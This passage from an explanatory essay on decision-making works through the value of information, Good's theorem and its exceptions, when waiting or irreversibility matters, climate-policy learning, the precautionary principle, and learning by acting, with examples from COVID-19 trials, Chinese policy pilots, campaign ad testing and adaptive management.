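GiveWell thought a new deworming experiment would be slow and expensive. The foundation faces a smaller version of the same choice, since it could run a pilot study before spending the $2 million. The pilot is worth running only if it might change the foundation's decision and if a better decision would be worth more than the money and time the pilot takes.

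### What information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be if a person learns something before making it. As the EA Forum's *Value of information* entry explains, this depends on how likely the information is to change the decision and how much of an improvement the change would be. In the 1960s the engineer Ronald Howard suggested calculating it by imagining a clairvoyant who can answer one question correctly. The clairvoyant's answer is worth the average value of the best choice after each possible answer, minus the value of the best choice now:

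value of information = [P(e₁) × best EV given e₁ + P(e₂) × best EV given e₂ + …] − best EV now

Suppose the foundation asks the clairvoyant whether its kind of campaign works. There is a 40% chance that the answer is yes, in which case the foundation runs the campaign, which is worth $10 million. If the answer is no, it takes the sure $2 million. It can therefore expect (0.4 × 10) + (0.6 × 2) = $5.2 million, compared with $4 million from campaigning without asking. Perfect knowledge is worth the difference of $1.2 million, so the foundation should never pay more than that to study the question.

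Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose a pilot gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the campaign works. It will give a favourable result in 42% of all cases, made up of 36% in which the campaign works and 6% in which it doesn't.

| Pilot result | Probability | Chance that the campaign works | Expected value of campaigning | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 42% | 86% | $8.57 million | Campaign |
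| Unfavourable | 58% | 7% | $0.69 million | Sure option |

If the foundation acts on the pilot's result, the expected value is (0.42 × 8.57) + (0.58 × 2) = $4.76 million, so the pilot is worth $0.76 million. If the pilot were right only 80% of the time, it would be worth $0.32 million, and below about 73% it would be worth nothing. For example, after an unfavourable result from a pilot that is right 70% of the time, the campaign still has a 22% chance of working and an expected value of $2.2 million. That is more than the sure option, so the foundation would campaign whatever the pilot found.

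Higher stakes can also make a study useless. If the law were worth $1 billion instead of $100 million, an unfavourable result from the 90% pilot would still leave the campaign worth $6.9 million, so the foundation should go ahead anyway. Before paying for research, a funder can write down what it would do after each possible result. If it would do the same thing every time, the research can't improve the decision.

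Conservation agencies have the same problem, because money they spend on research could go towards protecting species. *Quantifying the impact of uncertainty on threat management for biodiversity* describes how conservationists increasingly use value-of-information analysis to judge whether more data would improve management. It argues that research should concentrate on the uncertainties that matter most to the largest number of threatened species.

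### Why free evidence shouldn't hurt

Philosophers found it hard to justify the seemingly obvious view that people should prefer to know more. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes an example that Hosiasson, a Polish philosopher, published in 1931. A card from an ordinary pack has a 3 in 13 chance of being a jack, queen or king. If someone then notices a mark on its back and knows that only a fifth of marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, the chance becomes 1 in 5. Both probabilities are correct given the evidence behind them, so it isn't clear why the second is a better guide to action. Keynes had called a similar question "highly perplexing" ten years earlier.

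Hosiasson answered that people with more evidence can expect to gain more from their choices. Frank Ramsey had reached a similar result in a note he never published, and the statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known proof in a 1967 article. Good's theorem holds that a person who maximises expected utility never lowers it by looking at free evidence before choosing.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof with an analogy. Suppose the US government wants to maximise the country's total income after tax. It could choose one tax system for all fifty states, or it could give each state the system that works best there. Under the second plan, every state does at least as well as it would under any single system, so the whole country does too. A person who looks before choosing is like the government with fifty systems, because they can pick the best act for each possible piece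 of evidence. In symbols, where f(j, k) is what act j contributes to expected value through result k:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

Finding out more before acting doesn't raise the expected value when the same act is best after every possible result, as with the pilot that was right only 70% of the time.

The theorem is about averages, so free evidence can still mislead someone in a particular case. In 4% of cases, the 90% accurate pilot would lead the foundation to give up a campaign that works, and in 6% it would lead the foundation to run one that doesn't. Without the pilot, the foundation would run a campaign that doesn't work in 60% of cases.

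In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the assumptions that Good left unstated. One is that checking something doesn't change it. This assumption fails if you light a match to check that it's dry, because you can't use the match again. Another is that people are certain they will respond to the evidence correctly and then choose the best act. A foundation might reasonably avoid a free study if it knew that its board would panic at any bad result.

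Good also assumed that the evidence is free. Ahmed and Salow point out that this means gathering it takes no money or time and loses no opportunities. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to cases in which an observation makes some possibilities more likely but leaves people unsure what they observed.

### When free evidence can do harm

Gathering evidence sometimes makes an option worse. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes someone who would rather read a crime novel than a biography because of the suspense. If they first read a plot summary that reveals the villain, they will prefer the biography and enjoy their evening less. Even though the summary is free, reading it makes the novel less valuable to them by removing the suspense.

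Other people may also react to an inquiry. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* notes that one person's experiment may change what their competitors do, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists strategic settings among those where Good's guarantee breaks down. Suppose the foundation's pilot costs nothing but alerts the law's opponents, who then halve the campaign's effect. Following the pilot's result would be worth (0.42 × 4.29) + (0.58 × 2) = $2.96 million, about $1 million less than campaigning at once. The foundation would do better to test its methods where its opponents aren't watching, or to campaign without testing them.

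Risk aversion can also be a reason not to seek more evidence. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people may reasonably give extra weight to the worse results of a gamble. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that even weak evidence can sway a risk-averse person, so the danger of misleading evidence may outweigh the benefit of good evidence. Buchak uses this to defend some kinds of faith, such as trusting a friend to keep a secret without checking up on them.

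For example, suppose a funder treats a chance p of getting a better result as if it were only p². It can choose a project with an 80% chance of being worth $10 million and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, or an alternative that is certain to be worth $5 million. It values the project at 0.8² × 10 = $6.4 million, so it prefers the project. Now suppose it could see a free study that is right 70% of the time. An unfavourable result would lower the project's chance of success to 63% and its value to the funder to about $4 million, so the funder would switch to the alternative. Following the study therefore gives a 94% chance of at least $5 million and a 56% chance of $10 million. The funder values that plan at (0.94² × 5) + (0.56² × 5) = $6.0 million, which is less than $6.4 million, so it would rather not see the study. The study would do no harm to someone who maximised expected value,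 because they would choose the project even after an unfavourable result, when a 63% chance of $10 million is still better than $5 million.

The theorem can also fail for people who use a range of probabilities instead of a single number, as Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele showed in *Can free evidence be bad?* (2016). Suppose somebody can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a fair coin has landed heads. A friend who has seen the coin also knows whether some obscure claim is true. The buyer can say only that the claim is between 10% and 90% likely to be true.

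The friend offers to say whether the two "match", which they do if the coin landed heads and the claim is true, or tails and the claim is false. If they match, the chance of heads equals the chance that the claim is true, which is anywhere from 10% to 90%. If they don't, it equals the chance that the claim is false, which has the same range. Either answer therefore turns a 50% chance of heads into a wide range. A cautious person who buys only when the lowest probability justifies the price would then refuse a ticket they would otherwise have bought. Bradley and Steele prefer theories that allow such a person to avoid the evidence to theories that require them to.

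Evidential decision theory, the approach behind the earlier argument for voting in safe states, also conflicts with the theorem. Skyrms uses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a psychologist has predicted whether a person will take only a closed box or also take a clear one containing $1,000. The psychologist has put $1 million in the closed box only if she predicted that the person would take it alone. Now suppose the person may look inside the closed box before choosing, and the predictions are just as accurate for people given this option. Anyone who looks will want both boxes, whatever they see, and people who take both usually find the closed box empty. An evidential theorist would therefore refuse a free look, even though looking can't change what is in the box.

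Ahmed and Salow give a stranger example. An unmarked clock has a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows its position to three neighbouring numbers. If the hand points to 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even. Somebody who looks will therefore pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the number is even, and will lose. At every position, the glance makes the wrong answer look more likely, so they would do better not to look. The example depends on the disputed idea that people can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is. If they knew that the glance had left exactly those three numbers, they could work out that the hand points to the middle one.

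Most of these exceptions depend on disputed theories of rational choice, and they give an ordinary campaigner little reason to avoid research. Opponents' reactions and the drawbacks of waiting are more practical concerns.

### When waiting has a price

Suppose the foundation's pilot costs $0.3 million and takes so long that a later campaign would achieve only four-fifths as much. The delay might mean a one-in-five chance that the legislature votes before the pilot ends. A campaign after a favourable result would then be worth $6.86 million instead of $8.57 million. The expected value of waiting is:

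(0.42 × 6.86) + (0.58 × 2) − 0.3 = $3.74 million

That is $1.74 million more than the sure option. Campaigning at once is worth $2 million more than the sure option, so the foundation shouldn't wait. The pilot would still save the foundation from many wasted campaigns, but the foundation would lose more by delaying the good ones.

With this pilot, waiting is better only if the delay reduces the campaign's benefit by less than about 13%. Even a free pilot would barely be worth a delay that reduced the benefit by 20%. If the legislature won't vote for three years and the delay doesn't reduce the benefit, the foundation gains $0.46 million by running the pilot first. The calculation assumes that the pilot is a separate study and that the foundation learns nothing useful from the campaign itself.

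A campaigner who calls for more evidence should be able to say what that evidence might change and when it will arrive. Opponents of the law may call for more evidence too, because delay helps their side.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Waiting is more attractive when a mistake is permanent. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that comparing average costs and benefits can make an irreversible project look better than it is. Suppose a dam would be worth $10 million but would destroy a valley. If left alone, the valley is equally likely to be worth $2 million or $16 million, so its average value is $9 million and the dam appears slightly better.

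Now suppose that a survey will reveal the valley's true value within a year, and that a year's delay costs $1 million in lost electricity. If the valley turns out to be ordinary, the government can still build the dam and gain $9 million. If the valley is exceptional, the government keeps a valley worth $16 million. Waiting is worth $12.5 million on average, compared with $10 million for building now. The extra value of keeping a choice open is called option value. It exists here because the government can build the dam later but can't restore the valley. Without the survey, there would be no reason to wait.

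In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to businesses. Suppose a factory costs $10 million and is equally likely to bring in $18 million or $4 million. Its average profit is $1 million, so by an ordinary calculation the firm should build it. But if the firm could learn which case is true by waiting a year, and would lose only $1 million in sales, it could build just in the good case and make $7 million half the time, or $3.5 million on average. If the firm could instead resell an unsuccessful factory for the full $10 million, it should build at once, because it would make $8 million half the time and lose nothing otherwise.

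Both arguments are reasons to keep options open, but they can support opposite choices when preventing harm requires spending money. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports preventing permanent damage now, while Dixit and Pindyck's supports not spending money that can't be recovered. The foundation can't recover its $2 million if the campaign fails, but if it waits and the law is defeated, there may not be another vote for years.

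### Climate policy: act now or wait?

Climate change involves both kinds of irreversibility. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and a country that closes a coal plant early can't recover the cost if warming turns out to be mild. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of "Learning" in Climate Policy*, shows that these facts don't imply that governments should delay expensive emissions cuts until scientists know more, although many people have drawn that conclusion.

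Webster considers a government that chooses a level of emissions now, x₁, and another later, x₂. In one case it will learn how harmful climate change is before the second choice, and in the other it won't. Webster asks whether the prospect of learning should change the first choice. In a simple example, the first period costs ax₁ + b and the second costs:

cx₂² + dx₂ + ex₁² + fx₁ + g

The letters a to g stand for costs that depend on how harmful climate change is. No term contains both x₁ and x₂, so the government can find the best value of each separately. The best first choice is x₁ = −(a + f) ÷ 2e, where a, e and f take their average values. This holds whether or not the government will learn anything later. Today's emissions add to future damage through the terms ex₁² and fx₁, but they don't affect which later policy is best.

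Webster proves more generally that learning can affect today's choice only if that choice changes the marginal cost of later emissions (the cost of emitting a little more). Early cuts might do this by encouraging companies to develop cleaner technology, which makes later cuts cheaper. High emissions might do it by bringing the climate close to a threshold at which each further tonne does more harm.

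When there is such a link, learning can favour either a stricter or a looser policy today. Suppose severe warming would cause $100 billion of damage, mild warming would cause none, and deep cuts later could prevent all the damage. The deep cuts would cost $40 billion, or only $12 billion if early cuts had led to better technology. The table gives the expected net benefit of each policy in billions of dollars, assuming the government later makes the best choice it can.

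| Chance of severe warming | Cost of early cuts | If nothing will be learned | If the truth will be known in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | Early cuts −2, no early cuts 0 | Early cuts 6.8, no early cuts 6 |
| 90% | 26 | Early cuts 52, no early cuts 50 | Early cuts 53.2, no early cuts 54 |

In the first row, a government that will never learn more shouldn't make deep cuts, because they cost at least $12 billion and prevent only $10 billion of damage on average, so early cuts would be wasted. If it will learn the truth, it should make the early cuts in case the news is bad. Webster calls this the "precautionary case". In the second row, a government that will never learn more should certainly make deep cuts, so it should prepare for them. If it will learn the truth, there is a 10% chance that it won't need the deep cuts, which is just enough to make the preparation a bad investment. Webster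 calls this the "sunk cost" case.

Earlier economists had reached conflicting conclusions because they looked at different costs. Those who studied permanent environmental damage concluded that the prospect of learning more should lead to lower emissions, while those who studied long-lived investments in cutting emissions concluded the opposite. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that either answer was possible, depending on the shape of the cost curve, but his conditions were too restrictive to describe climate change well.

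Webster then tested the effect in a model of the world economy and climate developed at MIT. Industrialised countries set one limit on the growth of their emissions for 2010 to 2019 and another for 2020 to 2100. They were uncertain about how much the planet would warm, how quickly the oceans would absorb heat and carbon, and how much damage warming would do. Learning the truth usually changed the second policy, with an 80% chance of looser limits and a 14% chance of stricter ones. But the best policy for the first decade was to set no limits, whether or not the countries would learn anything.

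This result hardly changed when Webster extended the first period to 40 years or varied the discount rate, which sets how much less future costs count, from 0% to 10%. Webster found a difference only by assuming an 85% chance of high sensitivity to greenhouse gases, an 85% chance of slow absorption by the oceans and at least a 95% chance of high damage. Under those assumptions, the prospect of learning favoured stricter limits, but experts thought all three outcomes much less likely.

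These results are weak evidence for delay. The finding that countries should do nothing in the first decade depended on a 1994 estimate of climate damage, not on the prospect of learning. Learning had no effect because the model contained almost no links between the periods. For example, it left out sudden changes in ocean currents and the possibility that early limits would speed up innovation. When Webster added a strong effect on innovation, learning changed the first policy, leading to stricter limits when the chance of high damage was moderate and looser ones when it was high. Webster concluded that researchers couldn't answer the question with the climate models of the time.

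Webster, Jakobovits and Norton (2008), in *Learning about climate change and implications for near-term policy*, later used a different model and found another reason for different answers. The effect of learning depends strongly on whether the policy aims to balance costs against benefits or to keep warming below a fixed limit. Under a fixed limit, every tonne a country emits now leaves less room for emissions later. This links the two periods, which is why the result fits Webster's earlier proof.

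The same study found that learning about the climate may be slow. Scientists can estimate how sensitive the climate is by tracking temperatures, but this takes longer if they are also unsure how quickly the oceans absorb heat. Other measurements, such as sea-level rise, would help. A government that postpones emissions cuts "until we know more" may therefore wait much longer than it expects.

Webster thought the public argument over acting now or waiting to learn was really about how severe the damages would be and how much cuts would cost. People who expect small damages and expensive cuts favour delay, and those who expect the opposite favour acting at once, even if both groups believe the same things about future research.

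### The precautionary principle

At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to protect the environment. This is the best-known form of the precautionary principle.

The Rio wording rejects one argument for delay, but it doesn't require governments to act, and it covers only cost-effective measures. Environmental groups and scientists adopted a stronger version in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to carry it out.

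The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, the principle appears to forbid nuclear power because of the risk of accidents, but it also appears to forbid banning nuclear power, because a country that does so may burn more coal, which causes air pollution and climate change. Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice some risks and ignore others. The same objection applies to rules for new medicines, where both approval and delay can lead to deaths.

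Philosophers have proposed narrower versions that avoid this problem. Stephen Gardiner would have decision-makers choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad only if they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gaining more than that option guarantees, and the other options have realistic outcomes that nobody could accept. The foundation's decision doesn't meet these conditions, because a failed campaign wastes $2 million but isn't a catastrophe, and the possible gain matters a great deal.

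Daniel Steel adds a consistency test. If a possible harm is serious and well supported enough to justify a precaution, the precaution itself must not threaten a harm that meets the same standard. A country that wants to ban nuclear power because an accident is conceivable must also count every conceivable harm from the ban. If it counts only harms with good scientific support, it may find that only one of the two policies, banning nuclear power or keeping it, passes the test.

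Sprenger, in *Environmental Risk Analysis*, argues that precaution is more than a rule for making decisions, because it also applies to how scientists build and use their models. A precautionary policy should be robust, meaning it does reasonably well even if the preferred model is wrong. Webster's results illustrate the need for robustness, since one missing link in a model changed how governments should respond to the prospect of learning more.

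An agency can cite uncertainty as a reason not to act even under a precautionary law such as the Endangered Species Act. Geiling (2021), in *Can the Precautionary Principle Save the Endangered Species Act*, describes the case of the Arctic grayling, a salmon relative that lives in cold rivers. In the 1980s, conservation groups began asking the US government to protect it. The government refused in 2014, partly because nobody knew how the fish would respond to climate change.

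### When early protection is the mistake

In *Too Soon to Save*, Gurchani, Montoya-Teran and Bourgeois-Gironde (2026) found cases in which protecting nature early did worse than learning first, although people usually assume that early protection is the cautious choice. They simulated ecosystems in which planners didn't know which species depended on which others and couldn't easily reverse a decision to protect an area. They compared protecting areas early with studying the ecosystem before choosing.

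The areas that planners chose after learning had more evolutionary variety than those they protected early (5.23 compared with 4.41). Planners with complete knowledge would have scored 5.34, so learning first achieved almost 90% of the possible improvement. The areas chosen after learning also had a greater variety of ecological roles (1.39 compared with 1.25). Learning first helped most in highly connected ecosystems, where protecting the wrong part did the most harm.

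The researchers also tested the strategies with data on fish in the North-East Atlantic. The most abundant species there weren't especially likely to be the ones that held the food web together, so planners who simply protected areas with many fish could easily choose badly. Uncertainty about the food web fell steadily over time. The strategy that adapted to new knowledge again protected a more diverse set of fish, scoring 1.70 compared with 1.44 for the precautionary strategy.

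These results reverse the usual advice because protection is an irreversible choice in the model. Planners who could easily move a reserve would have little reason to wait. The case for waiting is also weaker when a species may disappear before the research is finished. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* considers when conservationists should bring the whole population of a species into captivity. Waiting lets them learn how fast the population is falling and gives protection in the wild more time to work, but the population may decline further. *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* notes that conservation generally works better when it starts early, and that detailed predictions may arrive too late when conditions change quickly.

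### How long is long enough?

Even people who agree to wait may not know when to stop. In *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) study this problem for organisations that can help only a few of the people at risk. For example, a hospital with too few intensive care beds could fill them now. It could also wait for test results that identify the patients who need them most, but the sickest patients may die in the meantime.

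In the researchers' model, each person has a fixed risk, p, that the planner doesn't know. In every period, a person has a chance p of giving a warning sign and then, unless helped, a chance p of being lost for good. The planner chooses one date to help the people with the most warning signs. Waiting lets the planner rank people's risk more accurately, but the people at highest risk tend to be lost first.

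The best date to act depends on how risk varies across the population. The first period of observation reveals the average of p, the second adds the averages of p² and p³, the third adds those of p⁴ and p⁵, and so on. These averages describe how risk is spread, but they may not be enough to choose the date. The researchers constructed two populations that look identical for two periods, although the best date is the fifth period for one and the first for the other. Observing more people during those two periods wouldn't help, because even an unlimited number would produce the same data in both cases.

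The researchers then tested 30 combinations of population, budget and time limit. Two periods of observation were enough to identify the best date in only one case, three in 16, and four in 27. However, choosing the wrong date didn't always lose much of the benefit. In the cases where populations that matched over two periods had different best dates, the loss that the researchers could prove unavoidable was typically about 1.4% of the possible benefit, and at most 6.3%.

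In most cases where the planner could identify a best date, it had already passed by then. The researchers therefore asked which of the remaining dates was best. They could determine this 49 times across the three lengths of observation, and in 44 of those it was best to act immediately. The model assumes that help always works and that each person's risk stays the same, so these proportions won't apply directly to a real hospital.

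A planner who loses the chance to act on one population while learning about it can use what they learned to act on time with the next similar one, but can't recover the lost chance if there is only one population. Similarly, a foundation that expects to fund many similar campaigns has more reason to run a pilot than one that will fund a single campaign, because the results can improve every later decision.

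## Does acting teach what waiting would not?

The pilot in the last section was a separate study, and the foundation had to delay its campaign while the study ran. A campaigner can also learn from the campaign itself, and some facts can be learned only that way. For example, nobody can observe how a law's opponents respond to a campaign until it begins.

According to the act-then-learn argument, a first step has value beyond its direct effect if it reveals something that waiting would not and people can use that knowledge to make a better second decision. The step can then be worth taking even if its direct effect alone wouldn't justify it. The argument assumes that people can withstand the loss if the first step goes badly and can change course afterwards, so it doesn't apply to irreversible steps.

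### A campaign in two stages

Suppose the foundation spends $0.5 million of its $2 million on an opening phase, which gives a signal of whether the campaign is working. The signal is right 90% of the time, like the pilot's, but it causes no delay. If the signal is good, the foundation spends the remaining $1.5 million on finishing the campaign. If it is bad, the foundation stops the campaign and puts that money into the sure option.

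As with the pilot, there is a 42% chance of a good signal, after which the campaign is worth $8.57 million. The plan's expected value is:

(0.42 × 8.57) + (0.58 × 1.5) = $4.47 million

That is $2.47 million more than the sure option would produce, whereas committing the whole $2 million at once would produce only $2 million more. The information is cheap because the campaign needs an opening phase anyway, so the foundation wastes the $0.5 million only if it stops. It stops in 58% of cases, which makes the average cost $0.29 million.

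Working in stages also makes more campaigns worth starting. The full campaign needs at least a 20% chance of working to match the sure option, while the staged plan needs only about 8%. At 15%, the staged plan is still $0.52 million better than the sure option, because the foundation would usually stop early. So a foundation that knows only that the chance is between 15% and 40% can conclude that it should start the staged plan.

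These results assume that a campaign that stops early has no effect, good or bad, and that the signal is right 90% of the time. If an abandoned campaign left the law's opponents better organised, stopping would cost more than the $0.5 million. If the signal were right 80% of the time, the staged plan would be only $0.04 million better than committing everything, and below about 79% it would be worse.

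The signal also has to come early. Once the foundation has spent more than about $1.3 million, it should finish the campaign even after a bad signal, because the small remaining chance of success is worth more than the money it would save by stopping.

### Exploring and exploiting

Someone who faces the same kind of choice many times has to decide how much to experiment. Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and can learn about a machine only by playing it. The gambler can exploit what they know by playing the machine that has done best so far, or explore by trying another, which may cost money now but lead to better choices later.

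Suppose a foundation will run three campaigns, one after another. Its familiar method wins half the time. A new method is equally likely to be a good one that wins 70% of the time or a poor one that wins 20%, so on average it wins 45%. If there were only one campaign, the foundation should use the familiar method. With three, it does slightly better by starting with the new method and going back to the familiar one after the first loss.

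If the new method wins the first campaign, the chance that it is the good one rises from 50% to 78%, and the foundation can expect 1.18 more wins from the other two campaigns. If it loses, the chance falls to 27%, and the foundation can expect one win from the other two by returning to the familiar method. The average total is 0.45 + (0.45 × 1.18) + (0.55 × 1) = 1.53 wins, compared with 1.5 from using the familiar method in all three campaigns.

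A foundation that follows this plan can still end up with the wrong method. Even if the new method is good, it has a 30% chance of losing the first campaign. The foundation will then drop it and never learn that it was good, because using the familiar method gives no information about the new one. Dropping it is still reasonable, since another trial would on average lose more than it gained. A foundation with more campaigns ahead of it should tolerate more losses before giving up, but a good method could still lose often enough to be dropped.

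Suppose that three separate foundations run one campaign each and can see one another's results. If the first tries the new method, it gives up 0.05 of a win on average, while the other two together gain 0.08. But each foundation prefers a 50% chance of winning its own campaign to a 45% chance, so each would rather let another experiment. If they all reason this way, nobody tries the new method. A funder who cares about all three campaigns therefore has a reason to pay for the first trial.

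The best amount of experimenting can also change suddenly. *Two-step adaptive management for choosing between two management actions* (Moore, Walker and colleagues, 2017) models a manager who has two options and one budget to divide between learning and acting. As trial results become noisier, the manager should at first spend more on learning, to get a clearer answer, but past a certain point should spend nothing on it. The paper applies the model to a choice between two diets for rearing hihi, an endangered New Zealand bird. The foundation's staged plan has a similar cut-off, since its opening phase is worth treating as a test only if the signal is right at least 79% of the time.

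### Treating patients with and without a comparison

The foundation's signal is accurate by assumption, but in practice people can act on a huge scale and learn very little. In the spring of 2020, doctors had few proven treatments for COVID-19 and couldn't wait for better ones. Britain and the United States both began treating thousands of patients, but only the British programme was set up to show whether the treatments worked.

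The British programme was a trial called RECOVERY. It began recruiting nine days after its researchers submitted their plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. Hospitals randomly assigned patients to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs, and the researchers could quickly drop a drug once its effect was clear. Recruitment started on 19 March 2020, and by 16 June the researchers had announced that the steroid dexamethasone saved lives (*Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective*). Dexamethasone cut the death rate among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial also found that hydroxychloroquine, which many people were promoting as a cure, didn't help.

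The American programme gave patients convalescent plasma, the liquid part of blood from people who had recovered and so had antibodies against the virus. The organisers planned for 5,000 patients and enrolled 105,717 in under five months, according to *Access to and safety of COVID-19 convalescent plasma in the United States* (Senefeld, Johnson and colleagues, 2021). About 25% of patients died within 30 days. Because the programme had no comparison group, nobody could tell how many would have died without the plasma.

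*Passive Immunity Trial for Our Nation (PassITON)* explains that, as a substitute, the programme's researchers compared patients whose plasma turned out to contain high, medium and low levels of antibodies. Among patients who weren't on ventilators, fewer died after receiving plasma with more antibodies. In August 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised plasma for emergency use.

RECOVERY then tested plasma with high antibody levels in 11,558 patients. *Convalescent plasma in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)* reports that 24% of each group died within 28 days, 1,399 patients with plasma and 1,408 without it. The researchers released this result on 10 March 2021. Six days later, the safety board of another plasma trial advised it to stop enrolling patients, as *A randomized placebo-controlled trial of convalescent plasma for adults hospitalized with COVID-19*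 reports.

The American programme did teach doctors that plasma was fairly safe, with serious side effects in fewer than 1% of patients. Its main purpose was to give people access to a promising treatment, and many of its hospitals couldn't have run a trial. *Estimated Clinical Trial Capacity of Sites Participating in the COVID-19 Convalescent Plasma* (Gustafson, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found that nearly half of the 2,239 sites had started no trials of any kind in the two years before the pandemic.

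But 378 of the sites did start randomised trials of COVID-19 treatments during those months, and only 78 started one for plasma. Gustafson and colleagues think a large joint trial at the better-equipped sites might have produced a stronger answer quickly. It would have needed only a minority of the patients, since RECOVERY's plasma trial had about one-ninth as many people as the American programme. Randomising need not have delayed treatment for long either, since RECOVERY began quickly.

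### Trials in the easiest places

A trial can also mislead if it takes place where success is most likely. Since the 1980s, China's central government has tried many policies in a few provinces, cities or counties before deciding whether to extend them nationally. *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021) uses 19,812 government documents to trace 633 of these experiments. About 46% of the policies never became national, so the trials were more than a formality.

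China's main planning agency says test sites should be "fairly representative", but in 81% of the experiments the chosen places were richer on average than the places left out. For instance, the government tested carbon trading in five cities and two provinces that were among the most developed in the country. Wang and Yang trace nearly half of this bias to politicians' incentives. Ambitious local leaders were more eager to take part, and ministers' political connections affected which places they chose.

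Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area involved while an experiment was running, particularly if their leaders had good prospects of promotion. This extra spending didn't continue when the policy became national, so other places got a weaker version of what the government had tested.

To find out whether the central government allowed for these advantages when it judged the results, Wang and Yang looked at test sites that received unexpected income from land during an experiment. Such a windfall is not evidence of whether a policy is good, but policies tested in those places were more likely to become national. Once those policies were national, areas that resembled the test sites benefited more than the rest of the country. Wang and Yang's 2025 article likewise concludes that the central government did not fully correct for these biases.

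Biased experiments may still be better than none. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, find that tighter central control after 2013 made policies less adapted to local conditions, often at an economic cost. The bias isn't inevitable either. Wang and Yang cite research that found little bias in experiments initiated by two research organisations, which tested small loans and cash payments to poor families.

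The foundation would make the same mistake if it ran its opening phase only in districts that already liked the law. Suppose a campaign that didn't work would still produce a good signal there 70% of the time, rather than 10%. A good signal would then raise the chance that the campaign works from 40% to only 46%, compared with 86% for an unbiased signal. The staged plan would be worth $1.93 million more than the sure option, a smaller gain than the foundation would get by committing everything at once.

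### Lessons that don't last

A campaigner who waits can study what worked for other people, but this is less useful if what works keeps changing, as it seems to in political advertising. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments from around the 2018 and 2020 American elections. In these experiments, 51 Democratic or left-leaning campaigns tested 617 of their own video advertisements. More than 500,000 people watched a randomly assigned video, either an advertisement or an unrelated public information film, and then answered questions about the candidates.

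The average advertisement raised support for its candidate by between 0.8 and 2.3 percentage points, depending on the type of election. Individual advertisements were commonly 50% more or less persuasive than average.

Nobody could have reliably picked the best advertisements in advance. The researchers tested many popular theories about what makes an advertisement work, such as attacking the opponent, making viewers angry or featuring ordinary people. Almost none of these features had a consistent effect, and some that seemed to help in 2018 didn't help in 2020. Pushier advertisements were the only partial exception. They made viewers like the candidate more in both the presidential and the other races of 2020, but this pattern didn't hold for how people said they would vote.

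Hewitt and colleagues then simulated the value of testing advertisements. They assumed that a campaign that doesn't test them gains one vote for every $200 it spends, that each new advertisement costs $15,000 to make, and that testing costs $2.50 per viewer. The best plan was to spend 10% to 13% of the media budget on finding the most persuasive advertisement and the rest on showing it.

| Media budget | Votes gained without testing | Extra votes from testing | Increase |
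|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5,000 | 1,581 | 32% |
| $5 million | 25,000 | 15,197 | 61% |

Richer campaigns gain more from testing because they can afford better tests and show the winning advertisement to more people. Hewitt and colleagues worry that testing therefore increases the influence of money in elections. If both sides test, some of the gains will cancel out.

The simulation assumes that the advertisements that do best in a survey also do best on television, and by the same proportion. The researchers know of no direct test of this, though they cite studies in which messages that did well in surveys also changed behaviour. Four of the eight authors have a financial interest in Swayable, the company that ran the experiments, but the academics analysed the data independently. The field experiments described earlier found that campaign contact in general elections persuades almost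 nobody on average, and finding a candidate's best advertisement would not help if none of them would change any votes.

The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that campaigns have to test their own material. A campaign couldn't learn which of this year's advertisements to run from more studies of past elections. But once it has made the advertisements, it can find out which is best with a survey, before it pays for airtime or starts the full campaign.

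### When learning isn't worth its cost

People who manage fisheries, forests and rivers make similar decisions year after year, so they seem to have an ideal opportunity to learn by doing. In the 1970s and 1980s, the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters argued that managers should treat each policy as an experiment and revise it as results came in, an approach called adaptive management. In its active form, managers vary what they do to test a theory. In its passive form, they choose whatever policy looks best, monitor the results and update their beliefs.

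One of the few long-running successes is the system that sets limits on duck hunting in the United States. Biologists long disagreed about whether hunting reduced the number of ducks or mostly killed birds that would have died anyway. Johnson and Pine explain in *Governing for Learning* that since 1995 the government has used several competing models of the duck population, giving more weight in the next year's rules to the models that predict better. If two models start with equal weight and one gave the observed number of ducks twice the probability that the other did, their weights become 67% and 33%.

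Such successes are rare. Doremus, in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, complains that American lawmakers and agencies routinely call for adaptive management without asking whether it makes sense. Doremus argues that it does only if managers lack information that matters to their decision, can get it in time to use it, and can change the policy afterwards. Even then, the improvement has to be worth the cost of the extra monitoring and analysis. Doremus wants agencies to examine these questions before they start and, for large programmes, to have outside experts check their reasoning.

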